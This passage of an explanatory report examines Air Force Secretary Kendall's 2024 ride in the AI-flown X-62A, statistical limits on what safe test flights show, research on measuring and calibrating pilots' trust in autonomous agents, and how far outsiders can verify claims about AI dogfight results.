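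It is less certain that he was trying to persuade pilots, though he did think they needed persuading. At the CSIS event, he said that letting go of the pilot's role would be "incredibly difficult" emotionally for the Air Force. In ChinaTalk's *Iran and the DIB with SecAF Frank Kendall*, an interview from March 2026, he said that political leaders can force a weapon on a service for a while, but the service will drop it once they leave unless it accepts the weapon culturally. These views gave him a good reason to get into the jet himself, but he didn't connect either remark with the ride, so this is an inference. The ride may not have worked very well on pilots, who would know how much protection the safety pilot gave him, and senators and the public were probably easier to impress.

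The budget motive is also an inference, because neither Kendall nor anyone else involved is on record as saying that the flight was meant to win votes. In 2024, the Air Force wanted to spend $8.9 billion on CCAs over five years and was discussing a fleet of 1,000 to 2,000. It hoped to pay less than about $28 million for each. A thousand at that price would cost $28 billion, more than three times the five-year request, before development costs. Kendall would therefore need Congress to keep funding CCAs long after he left office. The timing is suggestive, since he announced his ride to the senators who would decide on the first part of the money. The flight can't have influenced the choice of manufacturers, because the Air Force had already picked Anduril and General Atomics in April.

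Kendall had given a different reason for the flight, so Grant overstated the case in saying there was "just one reason", deterring China. But Kendall did talk about the flight in terms of a race, predicting that air forces without this technology would fall victim to those that had it. The X-62A's operators told Copp that no other country had an aircraft like it, and a picture of the Air Force's top civilian riding in it is one way to make a rival aware of that.

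Like Kendall, Lockheed Martin gained from the publicity. The next day it published *U.S. Air Force Secretary Kendall Flies in AI-piloted X-62A VISTA* (2024), pointing out that it had helped to host the flight and naming two of its own products aboard the jet.

### What accepting a risk can show

People often find it convincing when someone with a stake in a machine is willing to ride in it. In 1914, Lawrence Sperry wanted to show that his gyroscopic autopilot could keep an aircraft level, so he flew past the judges of an aviation safety contest near Paris with his hands in the air while his mechanic stood on the wing. The judges could see that the autopilot was working, because the mechanic's weight would otherwise have tipped the aircraft, and that two people were trusting it with their lives.

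The logic is that a person who doubted the machine would probably have stayed on the ground. How much the ride should change an observer's mind depends on the ratio

P(rides, if he believes in it) / P(rides, if he doubts it).

In a made-up example, an observer thinks an official is equally likely to believe in a new AI pilot or to privately doubt it. If the flight is dangerous, half of believers would go but only 5% of doubters. Believers are then 10 times as likely to go, so after the ride the observer should be about 91% confident that the official is a believer. If a safety pilot and automatic limits are added, half of believers would still go, but so would 40% of doubters. Believers are then only 1.25 times as likely to go, and the observer should be only about 56% confident.

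Kendall's flight was closer to the second case. The chief test pilot at Edwards considered these tests about as risky as flying an F-16 normally. If an agent had done something dangerous, a safety trip or the pilot behind Kendall could probably have stopped it. Kendall said before the flight that this pilot would be there, and afterwards that he "wasn't terribly worried about the risk of the autonomy". Both statements are consistent with complete trust in the agents, but also with trust in the safety pilot.

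The ride is still some evidence of Kendall's sincerity. Normal F-16 flying isn't safe by most people's standards, and it takes some nerve to pull 5 g at age 75 within 1,000 feet of another fighter. But his record is much better evidence. He had been arguing for this technology for years, both in front of cameras and in a classified book that few people would ever read.

The ride may be better evidence of the test team's confidence than of Kendall's. An accident with the Secretary of the Air Force aboard could have set the field back years, and the people who approved the flight knew the agents' faults far better than he did. They must have been fairly confident in the combination of agent, automatic limits and safety pilot. But they could also choose the agents and set-ups, and they presumably avoided the ones most likely to go wrong.

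Even if everyone involved sincerely believed that the agents were reliable, the agents could still have had a fault that appears on one flight in fifty.

### How much one safe flight can show

There is a simple way to calculate how much a run of safe flights can rule out. Suppose an agent has the same chance p of failing on every flight, and that the flights are independent. The chance of n flights in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a long clean run would be very unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

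(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Flights without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate per flight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For more than about 20 flights, dividing 3 by the number of flights gives nearly the same answer.

One safe flight is therefore very weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that failed on nine flights out of ten would still have a 10% chance of completing its first one safely. Adding Kendall's flight to ACE's 21 earlier ones lowers the upper bound on the failure rate only from 13.3% to 12.7%.

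There were about a dozen set-ups, and twelve runs without a failure would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 22% per run. If the three agents flew four runs each, the bound for any one agent would be 53%. These bounds apply only to runs of a minute or two. The runs also had the same weather, opponent and aircraft, so a problem that appears only in other conditions could have gone undetected.

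These figures are upper bounds, so they don't mean that the agent in Kendall's jet had a 95% chance of failing. The people at Edwards had good reasons to expect it to work, including a huge number of simulated fights and their experience with earlier agents. The calculation shows how much the flights alone can add to those reasons.

It also shows why the Air Force can't get a reliable agent through test flights alone. The X-62A can fly twice a day, so 300 flights would take at least 150 days of flying. The engineers would have to leave the agent unchanged throughout, whereas in ACE they could change agents almost daily. Even then, a 1% failure rate would be terrible for a fleet, because if 1,000 uncrewed jets each flew once, about ten would fail.

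### What a leader can learn in an hour

A table of failure-free flights leaves out nearly everything that happened on them. It would not show, for example, that the agent pulled up at the 10,000-foot floor and went back into the fight, because that was not a failure. Kendall felt the jet do it and remembered it two years later. He could also compare three agents within the hour and feel whether one flew more roughly than another. A test report might give the g-forces, but an engineer who has felt them may ask better questions about how they would affect a pilot.

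Kendall could also see how much people were still doing. The safety pilot set up each fight, let an agent fly for a minute or two, and then set up the next one. Watching this from the cockpit would give anyone a fairly accurate idea of how far the technology had got, which may be why Kendall's remarks a week later were more modest than many of the headlines.

Visiting Edwards also let Kendall question the test pilots directly instead of waiting for a summary to reach Washington. At the CSIS event, he said that much of the Pentagon's work gets done the day before the meeting with the boss. He also warned that a leader who isn't closely involved may find six months later that people have done something other than what he asked. He was talking about management in general, but his remarks are a good argument for the visit.

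One weakness of a visit like this is that everybody prepares for it, so the Secretary gets the agents that work and the set-ups the team has practised. A leader who wanted to know about the failures would learn more from an afternoon with the recordings of the ten worst flights. The sensation of flying can also mislead, because a smooth turn feels competent even if it was the wrong turn. And an hour in the air is very unlikely to include a failure that happens once in a hundred flights.

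Penney focused on the aircraft rather than its passenger. She thought the important thing was AI's move from simulation into real air, where wind and humidity differ from simulated conditions. She was right, but AI had been flying the X-62A since 2022, and the 2 May flight would have shown the same thing with a test engineer in the front seat.

### What Kendall has said since

Knox Press published Kendall's book *Lethal Autonomy* in July 2026 (Simon & Schuster, *Lethal Autonomy*, 2026). It describes how forces built around autonomous weapons might work on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. Kendall told Plenzler (2026, *Former Air Force Secretary Sounds the Alarm on Hegseth*) that the book grew out of his DARPA report and the Third Offset strategy, an Obama-era effort to find a leap in military technology that would put the United States well ahead of its rivals again. He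 told ChinaTalk that he and his colleagues had settled on a mixture of longer range, autonomy, and weapons cheap enough to buy in quantity, and that the book sets out what to build. He expects automated weapons to become the norm and worries that China will be quicker to accept the change.

The flight is evidence that software can handle a fighter well at close range, which is only a small part of this argument. It doesn't show whether uncrewed jets will be cheap, how far they will fly, or whether they can find a target that is trying to avoid detection.

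The Mitchell Institute's *Autonomy and AI Assessment with Honorable Frank Kendall* (2026) advertised an event on the book's subject, where Kendall described the ride again on 16 July 2026. In 2024 he had said the AI was roughly even with one very good pilot, but now he said it had been "as good as our best pilots", at least at this kind of fight. Military Times doesn't report any new results behind the change. Kendall remained in office for eight months after the flight, so he may have seen results that aren't public. His claim may also have simply become stronger with retelling. The 2024 version is safer to rely on, since he gave it six days after the flight and said who the opponent was.

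At the same event, Kendall said of the people who will work with CCAs, "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time," and he wanted them to do so through simulations and exercises, according to *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with what he told Copp just after landing in 2024, that he had seen enough on the flight to trust the AI with decisions about firing weapons. One possible explanation is that Kendall had been building his own trust for decades and the flight only added to it. An operator in her twenties who saw the photographs wouldn't have that history, and would be right to want more evidence than a one-hour flight.

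In 1975 Kendall served with a Hawk air defence missile battery in Europe, where his console had a switch that would let the system shoot down aircraft by itself. He told the CSIS audience that his unit never used it. In the X-62A he pressed the button about a dozen times, but the weapons were simulated and a pilot behind him could undo the decision.

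## Do pilots trust an AI that is flying them, and how is that measured?

Kendall only had to decide whether to get in the jet, but the pilots DARPA had in mind for ACE would have to decide every few seconds of a fight whether to keep watching the agent or do their own work. Researchers have studied that decision in real jets, recording when pilots took over, where they looked and how hard they were working. In one of the latest experiments, pilots reported more trust when a new system helped them divide their attention. But a pilot who trusts a bad agent is worse off than one who doesn't, and none of the published experiments shows that pilots in the air trusted the AI the right amount.

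### Too much trust and too little

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable a system is. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, makes this more exact with three probabilities, borrowed from the researchers Okamura and Yamada. P_auto is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task, P_man is the chance that the pilot succeeds by hand, and P_trust is the pilot's own estimate of P_auto. Then

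overtrust: P_trust > P_man > P_auto

undertrust: P_trust < P_man < P_auto.

Suppose an enemy is behind the aircraft, and the pilot would escape 70% of the time by hand. A pilot who overtrusts the agent might think it would escape 85% of the time when it would actually escape only 50%. The pilot would then leave it in control and lower the chance of escape by 20 percentage points. A pilot who undertrusts a better agent might think it would escape only 50% of the time when it would actually escape 90%, and would lose the same 20 points by taking over. A pilot with calibrated trust would estimate the second agent's chance of escape at about 90% and leave it in control.

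These definitions only count mistakes that lead to the wrong choice of who flies. A pilot who believes that a 90% reliable agent is 99% reliable is still right to let it fly, but may look away for too long. The University of Michigan's *Supporting Trust Calibration and Attention Management in Human-Machine Teams* covers this case by describing overtrust as leaving a machine alone for too long and undertrust as spending too much time supervising it. An overtrusting pilot might study the battle display for 30 seconds while the agent drifts towards a friendly aircraft. An undertrusting pilot might look outside every two seconds and miss a new group of enemies on the display.

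The ACE programme needed pilots to trust the agent neither too much nor too little, because the person aboard was supposed to manage the wider battle while the agent flew. DARPA wanted both to increase trust and to calibrate it, but these aims conflict if pilots start with too much. Taylor says a good system must sometimes warn its user to trust it less.

### What each measure misses

The obvious way to measure pilots' trust is to ask them in a questionnaire. This is easy to do, and it is the only one of these methods that measures what pilots believe rather than what they do. But pilots usually fill in the questionnaire after the flight. A pilot who was alarmed for ten seconds and relaxed for the next ten minutes has to reduce both to one number, and may remember the end of the flight best.

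Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, point out that most questionnaires measure how trustworthy the machine seems, whereas a decision to rely on it also depends on the risk and on other pressures at the time. A pilot with no attention to spare may rely on an agent they distrust. So a questionnaire and a behavioural measure can give different results even if both are accurate.

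ACE's main behavioural measure was time per disengagement, which Javorsek compared to the miles per disengagement that companies report for self-driving cars. If an agent flies for 60 minutes and the pilot takes over four times, the figure is 15 minutes. This measure is objective and easy to collect, but it is not very informative when takeovers are rare. Edwards Air Force Base reported that no safety pilot had to take over in the 2023 dogfights, so the figure would have been the same whether the pilots were nervous or relaxed. Pilots also take over for reasons unrelated to trust, such as other traffic, and may let an agent that worries them keep flying to avoid spoiling the test.

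Between takeovers, researchers can measure where a pilot looks. The ACE team tracked pilots' heads and eyes to compare the time they spent looking outside to check on the agent with the time they spent on their battle-management task, Javorsek explained in Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations*. As a simple ratio, a pilot who spends 15 seconds of a minute looking outside and 45 on the task scores 15/45, or about 0.33. A higher ratio suggests less trust. But pilots also look outside to find the enemy or ease nausea, and a low ratio could reflect a hard battle task rather than trust in the agent.

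Bodily signals have the same problem to a greater degree. Taylor lists heart rate, eye tracking and the skin's electrical response among the signals that could show trust during a dogfight, but all of them can also change because the aircraft is turning hard. Researchers therefore need to know how a dogfight affects a pilot's workload before they interpret any of these changes as distrust. If workload always jumps in a close pass, for example, a jump there is little evidence of distrust in the agent. In *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, a master's thesis at the University of Iowa, Thompson (2022) studied how pilots' workload responded to different phases of air combat while an autonomous pilot was in control. Thompson considered the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions, the pilot's other tasks and the information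 in the cockpit.

Each measure can partly make up for another's weaknesses. A pilot who looks outside constantly, is working hard and reports low trust afterwards probably distrusts the agent. But even if all the measures agreed perfectly, they would only establish P_trust. To find out whether that trust is calibrated, researchers also need P_auto, which sensors on the pilot can't measure.

### In the back seat of an L-29

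SoarTech led the first phase of ACE's trust research, with support from Collins Aerospace, Raytheon and the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*. The Iowa laboratory had L-29s, two-seat jet trainers that are nearly 60 years old and much slower than an F-16, but it had already equipped them for testing people in flight. OPL (2017) describes an earlier study in which the test subject sat in the rear cockpit while software assessed workload and performance in real time. The aircraft could also serve as a simulator while parked.

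In the early ACE flights, an AI calculated the control inputs for the L-29, and a safety pilot in the front seat carried them out. It seemed to the evaluator in the back seat that the AI was flying. The evaluator felt the turns and worked on the battle-management task while instruments recorded the evaluator's physical responses.

This arrangement let researchers study trust in a real aircraft before any agent was ready to fly one, and the safety pilot could refuse a dangerous command. But the evaluator sat behind the safety pilot, whose hands were on the controls and who may have smoothed out the agent's rougher inputs. An evaluator who relaxed may have been trusting the safety pilot rather than the agent.

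In *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (Lyons, Highland and colleagues, 2022), a human pilot followed an agent's directions. Six Test Pilot School students took part in dogfights against an adversary at low, medium and high difficulty. They rated how appropriate the friendly agent's behaviour was in each fight, on a scale the researchers had developed for the purpose. The ratings varied with the adversary's difficulty.

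Appropriateness is useful to ask about because an agent can win with a manoeuvre that makes its pilot sick, or lose after doing everything right. But the result also suggests that it is difficult to give an agent a single trust score, because a pilot may correctly judge the same agent to be sensible against one opponent and foolish against another.

*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes the main live-flight study. In nine short dogfight scenarios, an autonomous agent controlled the aircraft while the nine pilots in the study monitored it and did a mission-management task. The researchers recorded the pilots' eye movements, workload and performance on the task. They derived possible signs of trust from disengagements, how much the pilots cross-checked the agent, and workload, and used traditional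 questionnaires to validate these signs.

Highland and colleagues call this the first real-time measurement of objective indicators of trust in live flight of this kind. They say future work still had to sort the trust they measured into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. This is an important limit, because the measurements can show that a pilot's trust has changed but not whether the pilot trusts the AI too much or too little.

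In January 2023, a month after the first AI flights in the X-62A, the Test Pilot School held what DARPA called a Trust Capstone. It used simulators to gauge how well pilots and agents were aligned, and DARPA planned trust-calibration flights in the X-62A for later that year. In 2024, after the X-62A's dogfights, the Iowa laboratory took two L-29s to Edwards for 30 days, where they supported Have Fortitude, a project by a Test Pilot School instructor. Kohler writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and the Operator Performance Laboratory partner* that the project aimed to develop trust in autonomy for ACE.

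During the same deployment, students tried helmet tracking and large touchscreens, and cameras on the aircraft collected images of mock engagements for training future agents. The Air Force's announcement describes this equipment but gives no findings on trust, so Have Fortitude is evidence only that the school still had questions about trust a year after the 2023 dogfights.

### Helping pilots look at the right time

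Major Kyle Smith, a test pilot on the deployment, was then studying for a PhD at Iowa. He later published an experiment on attention with Thomas Schnell, who also worked on the nine-pilot study. Some of the data may have come from Have Fortitude, though neither account links them.

In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) had pilots work on combat-related tasks during live air combat manoeuvres while an AI agent's control of the aircraft was simulated. The pilots flew with and without a new attention calibration system, designed to help them divide their time between monitoring the agent and their other tasks. The researchers measured gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the system on, performance and trust went up, and workload went down.

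This is probably the most encouraging result from the ACE trust research. It makes sense because a pilot who knows when to watch the agent can ignore it the rest of the time and get more done.

However, overtrust could produce the same three results. If the system led pilots to stop checking on the agent, they would have more time for their other tasks, do them better, feel less busy and report more trust, until the agent made a mistake. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to make the agent fail in some fights and see whether pilots with the system caught the failures sooner than pilots without it.

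SoarTech worked on a related idea, a display to show the pilot how the agent was doing. Taylor describes a virtual reality prototype with three cues. One showed whether the agent rated its position as offensive, neutral or defensive. Another showed its estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, so "W30: 75" meant 75%. The third warned of the next hard turn, with a voice alert if the predicted g-force passed a threshold.

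Pilots found the first cue useful, though some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The win estimate was harder to get right. It helps pilots calibrate their trust only if the agent wins about 75 of every 100 fights in which the display shows "75". If the agent wins only 50 of them, a pilot who believes the display will trust the agent too much. Taylor concluded that the number probably needed to combine the agent's self-assessment with a third party's assessment.

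The display also had to update more slowly than the agents, which reassessed the fight several times a second, too often for a person to follow. A pilot who saw the estimate jump from 75 to 40 and back might lose trust in an agent that was flying well. The warning of hard turns didn't fully work during the evaluation, but SoarTech expected it to be more useful in a real jet, where the pilot would feel the turn.

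### A score from one to five

In the other line of research, pilots and novices supervise simulated drones, which makes it cheaper to vary the machine's reliability. Much of this research uses the Continuous Online Numerical Score (CONS), a trust rating from 1 to 5 that people can change at any time during a task. CONS is meant to fix the main fault of questionnaires, which is that people answer them too late.

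Hartzler and colleagues tested CONS on 28 people, 13 of whom had aviation experience. The participants flew simulated drones over Houston after a tornado, looking for survivors and bringing them supplies. Each person completed four 12-minute missions, two with four drones and two with eight. Software recommended flight paths, and the recommendations switched between good and poor every three minutes without warning. A poor one might send a drone through smoke.

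The researchers compared each rating with what the person did about the next recommendation. Accepting it without checking it suggested high trust, checking it first suggested moderately low trust, and rejecting it without checking it suggested very low trust. The ratings were related to the behaviour (p < 0.001). When people checked recommendations, they accepted 71% of the good ones but only 26% of the poor ones.

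The relationship was modest, and there was little evidence for its high-trust end. People checked 81% of the recommendations and accepted only 23 sets unread in the experiment. The statistical test also treated 749 responses as independent, although they came from 28 people. Some of the relationship could reflect a few trusting people who gave high scores and accepted everything. If so, the score would be better at distinguishing between people than at tracking one person's trust from minute to minute. Many participants also ignored the rating prompts until a researcher reminded them, which would be a problem in a fighter.

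In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) moved CONS to an F-16 simulator. Fourteen military pilots and 14 novices each commanded four uncrewed aircraft from a tablet while hunting air-defence sites. Each mission had five possible targets, some of which were decoys. The tablet showed a confidence score for each target, and participants were to treat any score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. After every decision, they learned whether they had been right.

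Average trust was 3.82 in missions with good or initially good recommendations and 2.37 in the others. This is the best evidence here of something like calibration, because the researchers varied the machine's reliability and participants' trust changed accordingly. But participants had unusually good feedback, whereas a pilot in a war may not find out for days, if at all, whether a target was a decoy.

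Scielzo and Lin also concluded that first impressions anchored trust. When accuracy changed partway through a mission, trust didn't change significantly. If this is right, it is worrying, because a pilot whose drones start well and then go wrong would be slow to notice. Hartzler and colleagues had similarly found that people were more likely to reject good recommendations in missions that began with poor ones.

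The F-16 experiment can't fully separate the effect of first impressions from that of overall quality. Three of the five recommendations were good in the mission that started well, and three were bad in the one that started badly, so participants may have been responding to the majority. The paper's schedule and text are also inconsistent about which recommendations were accurate in two of the four missions, so the anchoring result needs to be replicated.

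Trust scores on CONS had no significant relationship with performance in either experiment. In the F-16 simulator, trust scores on a longer questionnaire had a significant correlation of 0.41 with identifying targets correctly. Good recommendations would have raised both trust and performance, so this correlation doesn't mean that trust made people perform better.

Scielzo and Lin also tried to measure trust through bodily signals, but the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless wristbands and they lost much of the data. Pilots' heart rates showed a statistically significant difference around the messages that told them whether they had been right. But the difference was only about 7% of a standard deviation, and bad news might affect a pilot's heart rate without changing their trust in the drones.

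### Reading trust from the eyes

In *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms*, Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues (2024) investigated whether gaze could reveal trust automatically, so that pilots wouldn't need to rate it. They used eye-tracking data from 22 of the participants in the tornado experiment. For each CONS rating, they mapped where the person had looked in the previous 30 seconds and labelled the rating as high or low compared with that person's median.

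People's gaze was more scattered before low ratings than before high ones, as if they were checking the machine's work. This fits the idea behind ACE's cross-check measure, although these people were looking at a map on a screen rather than out of a cockpit.

Gibbs and colleagues then trained several programs to predict trust from gaze. The best was right 76% of the time, and they concluded that the approach was viable. The detailed figures suggest otherwise. The program identified 100% of the low-trust cases, and 76% of the cases it labelled as low trust were labelled correctly. If 76% of all the cases were low trust, a program that ignored the data and labelled every case as low trust would produce the same three figures.

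The trained program seems to have learned little except that low trust was more common. If it had also recognised many high-trust cases, its accuracy would have been noticeably higher than 76%, though rounding could hide a few successes. The other programs were 70% to 74% accurate, so none of them beat always answering "low trust". A version meant to work on people who weren't in its training data also did poorly.

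Scattered gaze may still be a sign of distrust on average, but that is far from enough for a cockpit display to detect, 30 seconds into a fight, that a particular pilot is trusting the agent too much.

### One bad drone among four

When one of a pilot's drones makes a mistake, the pilot has to decide how much to trust the others. Earlier laboratory work had found that one unreliable part of a system could lower people's trust in the reliable parts, which researchers call contagion or the pull-down effect. Joseph Lyons, who had led the study with six students in live flight, looked for this effect in fighter pilots with colleagues at the Air Force and two contractors, but they did not find it.

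*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports that thirteen experienced fighter pilots flew six scenarios, each with four drones, in a cockpit simulator. In four scenarios, one of the drones made an error. *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* (Mator and Piper), written while the experiment was under way, says the faulty drone lagged behind in formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot didn't report this within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. After each scenario, the pilot chose one drone to attack a valuable ground target, then rated their trust in the drones and how much mental effort the drones required.

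The faulty drone took more effort to deal with, but it didn't significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the other three. In some scenarios, the researchers tested whether they could keep distrust from spreading between drones by giving them two different names, "SNAKE" and "LION", and suggesting that the two types had different capabilities. This made no detectable difference.

Lyons called the sample "pretty small" and wanted others to repeat the work. As a rough guide, a simple comparison of 13 people under two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.85 standard deviations, which is large for psychology, so the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust in the other drones. The error was also mild, and pilots might react differently to a drone that fired at a friendly aircraft.

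Mator and Piper say pilots should ideally judge each drone separately, so that one drone's fault doesn't bias their view of the others, but this is also debatable. They are right about a hardware fault such as a loose cable. But if all four drones run the same neural network, they probably share its weaknesses, so a strange decision by one is good evidence about the other three. A pilot who kept trusting those three would be overtrusting them. The right response depends on whether the fault is in the hardware or the software, and a pilot who sees a drone fall behind usually can't tell which.

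### What real flight adds, and what it costs

Hartzler and colleagues say that trust requires vulnerability, and they want future versions of their task to have more serious consequences. No one in their experiment could be harmed if the simulated drone flew through smoke. In a jet, a bad decision by the agent can injure the evaluator, and even a good decision can press them into the seat or make them ill. A pilot may rate their trust in an agent 5 out of 5 in a simulator, then start watching it closely after the first unexpected turn in the air.

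Live flight doesn't make the danger fully realistic, because a safety pilot removes most of it, as on Kendall's ride. An L-29 also can't reproduce everything an F-16 does. Still, researchers can use it to study how pilots divide their attention while the aircraft is really turning, which they can't do in a laboratory.

The main limitation of the live-flight experiments is how few people took part. The two with published numbers had six and nine participants. If all nine pilots in the larger experiment flew all nine scenarios, they flew 81 fights, but that is much weaker evidence about pilots in general than one fight each by 81 pilots. The six participants in the smaller experiment were students at a school that teaches pilots to assess unfamiliar aircraft, so they might be better than squadron pilots at noticing when an agent is doing badly.

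Experimenters also can't make a real aircraft fail as freely as a simulated drone. The early L-29 arrangement, in which a human carried out the agent's commands, offers a way around this that seems underused. Researchers could have swapped in a deliberately poor agent and relied on the safety pilot to prevent an accident. If pilots' trust fell with the worse agent and recovered with the better one, that would be evidence that they calibrate their trust in flight.

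A few hours of flying also can't show how trust changes over months. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights between 2021 and 2023 to study how trust formed, lasted and faded. They argue that models that treat trust as a fixed result of certain factors miss these changes. Their data came from normal autonomous flying rather than combat, but a squadron would get to know its agents over a similar period. Pilots might stop checking an agent that had worked perfectly for a year.

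### From the cockpit to the wingman

DARPA wanted experience with the agents to prepare pilots for working with uncrewed aircraft, but none of these experiments tested whether it does. To test this, researchers would need to measure the same pilots' trust first in an agent flying their own aircraft and then in one flying a drone beside them.

Some of a pilot's trust in an agent could plausibly carry over to another aircraft. A pilot who has felt the agent turn, recover and keep its distance knows something about how it flies. That knowledge is still useful in the second aircraft, and may be especially useful if both run the same software.

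But the pilot can no longer feel what the agent is doing or take over its controls. They are also in less danger if it crashes, so they may reasonably let it take risks they would never accept aboard their own jet. They will probably also ask it to do more than manoeuvre, and learning to trust an agent in a turning fight teaches a pilot almost nothing about whether it can tell a target from a decoy.

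The drone experiments also give some reason to doubt that trust carries over from one aircraft or mission to the next. The 13 fighter pilots seemed to judge each drone by its own behaviour, and Scielzo and Lin thought that people's trust largely reset at the start of each new mission. If pilots judge every aircraft and mission separately, being flown by an agent may do little to make them trust it as a wingman.

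The equipment for a proper test already exists. TWZ reported that in later flights, a battle manager in an L-39 assigned targets to two AI-controlled L-29s. Half of a group of pilots could first fly in the back of an L-29 with the agent in control, before the whole group commanded the same agent from the L-39. The test would also need some fights in which the agent performs badly, because otherwise the pilots who trusted it most would always seem to be the best judges of it.

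## How far can outsiders check the claims made about AI dogfights?

Outsiders can check claims about the 2020 simulator contest fairly well, but they can hardly check those about real dogfights. The US military seems never to have published a score for the 2023 flights, and a widely read claim that AI was already beating pilots in the air has no named source. The best public evidence suggests that by 2024 the agents were about as good as one experienced pilot at close range. By then China had also flown an AI against a human in small real aircraft, despite an American report that it hadn't.

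### What different kinds of evidence allow

Outsiders can most easily check claims about contests that anybody can watch. APL streamed Falco's 5–0 win in 2020, so a Navy squadron commander could analyse the fights and count each side's gun attacks. But outsiders can't tell from a video how the agent was trained or how the simulator scored a shot.

Technical papers give outsiders more to check. Pope and colleagues gave the damage formula, the rewards and the agent's record, including its losses, so another team could build a similar agent and see whether it does about as well. A paper can also help readers see how little a win rate means. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (Han, Cheng and Lv, 2024) reports that an agent trained to choose among eight basic manoeuvres won 85.75% of its simulated fights. Its opponent was the scripted program it had trained against, so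 the win rate is weak evidence of how it would do against others. The agent also had positive results against unfamiliar opponents, which matter more.

An official statement usually comes with less data, but it has somebody's name on it. Kohler writes for the Air Force that no safety pilot had to disengage the AI in the 2023 dogfights. Outsiders can't check this, but it is probably true, because enough people at Edwards and at the contractors would know if it were false. The bigger problem with such statements is that officials leave things out.

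Companies also leave out details, and they have products to sell. Ryan reported 27 intercepts from the X-62A's infrared tests, but the announcements didn't give the number of attempts, so outsiders can't calculate the success rate. More recently, Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026) reported in *FQ-44A Fury* that two of Anduril's uncrewed jets had flown coordinated air-combat manoeuvres on 26 October using Shield AI's software. This is progress for uncrewed aircraft, but it doesn't show that they can beat an opponent.

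A claim without a named source is the hardest to check, and the most quoted claim about the X-62A's results is one of these.

### Who won in 2023?

The Air Force and DARPA waited seven months to announce the September 2023 dogfights. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that officials at an April 2024 briefing refused to give the win-loss ratio for "national security reasons". Hefron, who ran ACE, also said that asking who won didn't capture the nuance of the tests, which were meant to find a safe way to test such agents. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that Colonel Valpiani said only that the agents had "performed well in general".

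Kendall had been less careful four months earlier, in December 2023, when he told a defence forum that DARPA had just briefed him on its work pitting crewed fighters against uncrewed ones. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes him as saying, "The AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He didn't say whether he meant the September flights, simulations or both, or how DARPA had structured the test.

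Kendall attributed the AI's wins to speed, saying that the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act while the AI needs a microsecond. The microsecond figure is far too low for the agents whose timing is public. Falco changed its commands about ten times a second, so it could take up to a tenth of a second, or 100,000 microseconds, to respond to something new. That is perhaps three times faster than a pilot, rather than hundreds of thousands of times faster.

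The following May, in a story KSL ran as *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader*, the Associated Press wrote that some versions of the AI were "already beating human pilots in air-to-air combat". The story doesn't give a source for this claim. The reporter had watched Kendall's flight and quoted the test pilots, so her source may well have been good.

But some versions could beat human pilots without any version being better than a human pilot. Suppose ten versions each fight six times against pilots who are exactly as good as they are. The chance that a particular version wins at least five of its six fights is 7/64, or about 11%. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

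1 − (57/64)¹⁰ ≈ 69%.

A visitor to this imaginary programme would probably hear, correctly, that one version was beating the pilots.

Kendall's description of the fights he saw that month, "roughly an even fight", deserves more weight than either of these claims because he described the opponent and had good reason to want a better result. But it doesn't show who won the previous September, and all three statements could be true. The agents might have won routinely in one set of tests and only about half the time in another.

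Details also change as other people retell them. If the official figure of 1,200 miles an hour was the jets' closing speed, each was flying at about 600 and neither was supersonic. Kaye, in *US Air Force Reveals First AI vs Human Dogfight*, wrote that both were flying at nearly twice the speed of sound.

### What a useful score would include

A bare win-loss ratio wouldn't settle much, because the result depends heavily on who starts behind whom. Imagine an agent that wins 90% of the fights it starts on the offensive, 50% of those it starts from neutral and 20% of those it starts on the defensive:

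| Offensive starts | Neutral starts | Defensive starts | Expected wins out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 21.5 (72%) |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 11 (37%) |

The same agent routinely wins the first test but loses the second badly. ACE used defensive, offensive and nose-to-nose set-ups, but nobody has said publicly how many of each.

An agent's reported success rate also depends on the scoring rule. An agent with 10 wins, 5 losses and 15 draws won a third of its fights, won two-thirds of those that weren't draws, and was unbeaten in 83%. Outsiders would need to know how the testers counted draws and how they scored fights in which a safety trip cut off the agent. If the testers excluded those fights, the agent's score would leave out some of its worst flying.

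An overall score might also combine results from several versions of an agent. Valpiani told reporters that the team could switch between versions of the same agent in the air between fights. This was useful for development, but readers would need separate results for each version to judge any one of them.

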